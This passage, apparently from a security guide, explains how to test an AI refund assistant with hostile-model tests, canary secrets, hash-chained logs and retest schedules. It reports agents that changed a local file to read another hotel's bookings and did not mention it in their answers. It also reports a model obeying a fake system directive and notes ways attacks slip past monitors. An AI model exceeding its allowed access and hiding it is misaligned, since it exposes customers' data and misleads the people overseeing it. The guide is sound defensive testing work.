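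Permissions can also change during a session. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a support-ticket agent that keeps relying on permissions checked earlier. An attacker who takes over one of its components then reaches billing and refunds. The shop can test for this by withdrawing an account's access during a session and confirming that the next call fails.

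The tests need two controls. The testers should switch off the ownership check in the test system and confirm that the first test then fails, which shows that it can detect a missing check. They should also confirm that the refund service approves honest claims, because a service that refused everything would pass all four tests.

### What published tests found

*Parallax* (Fokou, 2026) calls this method "Assume-Compromise Evaluation" and uses it to test a checking layer that sits between an agent and its tools. The test software bypassed the agent's model and sent 280 harmful tool calls directly to the layer. With default settings, the layer blocked 277. The other three were ambiguous actions that a language model acting as a judge had let through. The strictest settings blocked all 280, but also blocked 18 of 50 legitimate actions.

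The first round of testing revealed gaps in the policy, such as unprotected credential files, and Fokou closed them before measuring these results. Fixing the gaps was a good use of the test, but the scores may now overstate how well the system would handle attacks outside the set. Fixed policy rules handled only 43 of the 280 calls. Most of the others depended on a classifier, pattern rules or the judge, so a reworded attack might get a different verdict. A score of 277 out of 280 would be a failure for the shop's four properties.

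The hostile program needs every route that the real agent has. Baig and colleagues gave agents a tool for reading hotel bookings. Each agent was working for one hotel, but its user had rights to three. In trials with a plausible business request, agents requested another hotel's bookings 26 times, and the server returned them every time. The server enforced the property "agents read only hotels their user may read" but not "agents read only the hotel they are working for", so whether a system passes a test can depend on how the property is worded.

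The researchers then removed the hotel field from the tool, so no call could name another hotel. In 12 of 56 trials, the agent still got the other hotel's data. These agents had access to files on the machine, and they changed the record of which hotel they were working for. None of the 12 mentioned this in its answer, but the researchers detected it because they took their results from the server's audit log. A hostile program limited to the listed tools would not have found this route. The shop's assistant can't reach any files, but many coding agents can.

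### What trials on the real model measure

Fokou also ran the attacks on three real models. None of the attacks succeeded, with or without the checking layer, so a product with no enforcement would have scored perfectly. Trials like these estimate how often a model makes a bad proposal, whereas the hostile-model test checks what a bad proposal can do.

The shop still needs the trials with the real model and filters, because its hostile program could issue an unrequested €38 refund or put a fraudulent phone number in a reply without breaking any of the four properties. Only those trials can show how often that is likely to happen.

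The testers should record what stopped each attack, as Han did. If the refund service blocked it, the result isn't evidence that the model is resistant. Baig and colleagues at first credited the model with resistance in trials where the tool couldn't serve the request, and had to correct their analysis.

### No successes in 300 trials

Suppose 300 attack trials on the real model produce no successes. If the true success rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing none in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

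$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 300 trials it gives 1%, so 100,000 hostile attempts could still produce about 1,000 successes. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials without a success. Small studies show much less. In one of Baig and colleagues' comparisons, three versions of GPT-5.6 resisted all 30 attacks, 15 of them in the user's message and 15 in data that a tool returned. That is compatible with a true rate of up to 11% by their slightly different formula.

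The rule applies only if the trials are a fair sample of the attacks the product will face. Testing one wording three hundred times is closer to running a single trial, since another wording might work every time. Attackers who adapt can also try attacks that aren't on the testers' list.

NIST, the US standards agency, concluded from its early experiments that evaluations of agents need to be adaptive, because red teaming (having testers act as attackers) can find weaknesses that known attacks miss. In 2026, NIST again stressed that real attackers tailor their techniques to particular targets and defences. The shop's testers should therefore be able to study each refusal and try again. They should report how many attempts they made, how long they had and what they knew about the design. A reviewer would learn more from "Two people with the source code found nothing in a week" than from the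 results of 300 fixed attacks, although that finding doesn't give a rate.

### Planting test secrets

A planted secret is a fake key, address or phrase that has no legitimate use, so any use of it points to a leak. Dragos planted such secrets in prompts to find breached providers, and the shop can do the same on a small scale:

1. Generate a different random value for each place: the system prompt, the staff handbook, a test customer's order notes, the server's settings and the logs.
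2. Use a different value for each route as well. A test ticket sent to one provider should contain a different key from the same ticket sent to the other.
3. Record each value, its location, its route and its dates in a list outside the product.
4. Make each key open only an empty account that raises an alarm when someone logs in, then use one deliberately to check that the alarm works.

Logs can make the source of a leak unclear because they copy the prompt. If someone uses a fake key from a test ticket, they might have found it at the provider or in the shop's own log. The server can make the two sources distinguishable by replacing the key with a different fake one before it writes the log entry.

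To detect attacks on a running agent, *AgentShield* (2026) adds three fake tools that no legitimate task would need and checks every outgoing tool call for planted values. The checks add less than 50 milliseconds per call. However, an injected instruction that uses only the real refund tool wouldn't trigger either alarm, and a search for exact values can miss a planted value that the agent has rewritten.

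If no alarm sounds, that is weak evidence that nothing leaked. Suppose a thief tries each stolen key with probability $u$, independently. The chance that $k$ stolen keys all stay silent is

$$(1-u)^k$$

If the thief has stolen 20 keys and has a 5% chance of trying each one, there is a 36% chance that the shop gets no warning. With about 60 stolen keys, that chance falls to 5%. The shop won't detect a thief who never tries a login.

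### Logs that can explain a decision

A customer might ask in March why the assistant refused her a refund in October. By then the price, the refund limits and the model may all have changed. The refund service already logs each call, the decision and the version of the rules. It also has to log the facts it used, such as the order's owner, its price and the running totals. The shop can test the log by running the facts from an old entry through the recorded version of the rules, which should produce the same decision. The model may not produce the same output twice, so the log has to contain its original output.

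*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* also recommends logging the model version, the prompts, the tool definitions and every network destination in append-only storage that the model can't access. Under guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, agents likewise must not have write access to logs, and a person must review any request to delete them.

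To detect tampering, Fokou's system links its log entries in a hash chain. Each entry $e_i$ gets a fingerprint that also depends on the previous one:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i)$$

Changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. An intruder who controls the whole log could recompute them all, so the shop should regularly copy the latest fingerprint to a separate system.

David C advises operators to log enough to spot suspicious activity, which may include the model's full input and output. He also recommends watching for failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. But full contexts contain customers' data and sometimes secrets, so the shop can redact them and keep them for a few weeks under tighter access, while keeping the short decision entries for years. After a full context is deleted, the shop can still settle a dispute from the decision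 entry, but it can't find out which sentence in the context influenced the model.

### When to test again

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends recording a hash or signed version of every part, from the model to the tool definitions, and treating any change as a new security-relevant release. The hostile-model test costs little to run, so the shop can run it automatically on every release. The other tests depend on what changed:

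| Change | What to repeat or extend |
|---|---|
| New model or version | Attack trials, honest requests and tests of the filters |
| New tool | Hostile-model test with the new calls, and a review of the property list |
| New router or provider | Planted secrets on the new route, and the list of approved addresses |
| New prompt or document collection | Search of recorded contexts for credentials, and attack trials |
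| New permission or refund rule | Calls that the rules must refuse and calls they must allow |

The last row needs both lists because widening one permission can block a legitimate call as well as allow a forbidden one, as Shivakumar and colleagues showed.

Results for one model don't carry over to the next. In Baig and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4-mini followed a message posing as a system directive in all 18 trials, while the three GPT-5.6 versions followed it in none of 15. Another update could make a model worse at resisting such messages, and a model can change while keeping its name, so the shop should run a small set of attack trials every week.

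### Official guidance so far

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that current evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which they say makes reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". That is a fair assessment of tests of an agent's behaviour, but it is too pessimistic about a check of who owns an order, which doesn't depend on wording and programmers can test like any other software.

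In January 2026 the US government asked for information that may inform its methods for assessing agents (Federal Register, 2026). *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice in August and is still working on formal guidance. The interim advice is to avoid relying solely on a model's built-in safeguards, to monitor agents, and to be able to halt them immediately. The shop can test whether it can halt the assistant by stopping it during a batch of test refunds and checking that no further calls run.

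OWASP (2025) released a list of the ten main risks for agentic applications in December 2025, and has since added a classification of red-teaming methods, according to BriefGlance's *OWASP Expands AI Security Playbook for Autonomous Agentic Systems*. Fokou's summary of the list includes tool misuse and abuse of identity and privileges. The shop can check which of its properties covers each risk.

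### What a reviewer should ask for

The NCSC considers an agent unready for deployment if its operator can't "understand, monitor or contain" its actions, in a passage quoted by Greenberg, in *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*. A reviewer can ask the operator for:

- the security properties in writing, with the software that enforces each one
- results of the hostile-model test on the current release, including a run with each check switched off
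- the number of attack trials on the real model, the highest success rate still compatible with the results, and whether the attackers could adapt
- the list of planted secrets and the date when someone last tested the alarms
- a past decision, chosen by the reviewer and reconstructed from the logs
- a history of changes to models, tools, routers, prompts and rules, with the tests that followed each one
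- the result of the latest drill in halting the agent
- the risks that no check covers, and the name of the person who accepted each one
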